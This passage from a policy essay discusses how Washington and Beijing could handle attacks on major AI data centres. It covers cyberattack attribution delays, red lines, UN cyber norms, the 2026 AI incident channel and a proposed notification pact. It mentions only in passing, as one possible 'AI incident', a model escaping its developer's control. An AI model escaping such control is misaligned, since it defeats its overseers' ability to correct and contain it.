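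A cyberattack might take longer than a week to trace. In February 2018 malicious software disrupted the opening of the Winter Olympics in South Korea. Its makers planted false clues pointing to North Korea, and some early analyses linked the code to China. Researchers at the security company Kaspersky exposed the false clues about a month later, and in 2020 the United States charged Russian military intelligence officers with the attack. Nobody was preparing to retaliate in 2018, so the delay did no harm. After the loss of a major AI data centre, a president would have to resist demands for action while investigators traced the attack.

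### Shared red lines

China's warning in 1950 failed because Washington did not believe it. In 1965, during the Vietnam War, China used a British diplomat to tell Washington that it would not start a war, but that if the Americans bombed China, the war would have no limits. American leaders remembered Korea, and they bombed North Vietnam but did not invade it, even though China sent more than 300,000 troops there over the next few years, some of whom fired on American aircraft.

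Kempkey and colleagues say that mutual recognition of nuclear red lines helped keep the Cold War from becoming a superpower war. No comparable understanding protects data centres. Biden and Xi promised in 2024 to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons, but that promise does not cover attacks on compute. In 2015 a group of governments including the United States and China endorsed voluntary United Nations cyber norms, under which states should not damage each other's critical infrastructure in peacetime or knowingly let others use their territory for cyberattacks.

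The second of those norms comes close to a rule about third parties, but neither applies to missiles, and compliance has been poor. In February 2024 American agencies said that Chinese government hackers had hidden in American power, water and communications systems, apparently to prepare for sabotage in a future crisis, which China denied. A norm is unlikely to restrain either side if each believes the other is already preparing to break it.

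### What have Washington and Beijing agreed about AI?

American and Chinese officials held a formal meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They agreed on a more permanent arrangement in September 2026, when Xi visited Washington for his second meeting with Trump that year. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The White House said the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, and would set up a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called them an AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. The names differ mostly because Trump calls AI in general "super intelligence".

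Both announcements referred to the "next exchange", which suggests that talks had already begun. The White House said that exchange would take place by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The two governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). New Vision's *China, US to open AI 'communication channel' after summit* (2026) described the summit as producing few breakthroughs. It reported that Trump and Xi had also discussed the war in Iran and planned to meet twice more before the end of the year.

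The new AI channel was announced in less detail than the nuclear hotline, to which some headlines compared it. The 1963 hotline agreement specified the equipment, the cable route and a backup radio circuit. The announcement of the AI channel does not specify who will answer, how quickly, or what counts as an incident, and it does not mention attacks by third parties. An "AI incident" could mean a model that escapes its developer's control, a cyberattack carried out by an AI system, or a missile that hits a data centre. Officials might reasonably think that a missile strike belongs in the military channel, where the officers on duty may know little about what the data centre was doing.

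Washington and Beijing could close this gap by adapting an agreement that the United States and the Soviet Union made in September 1971. Each promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or "other unexplained incident" that might involve a nuclear explosion and create a risk of nuclear war. That wording would cover a third country's bomb, even if nobody yet knew whose it was. Washington and Beijing could make a similar promise about any major attack or unexplained failure at a large AI data centre, including one on an ally's territory.

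Neither government would want to tell its rival how badly it had been hurt, and a government that had secretly carried out the sabotage would lie. A promise to notify would be easier to keep after a missile strike such as Iran's, which everyone can see. American officials needed no special agreement to show Chinese officials evidence about the missile strike in Jordan. A standing duty to notify would matter more if the next attack came while Chinese officials were refusing American calls, as they did in February 2023.
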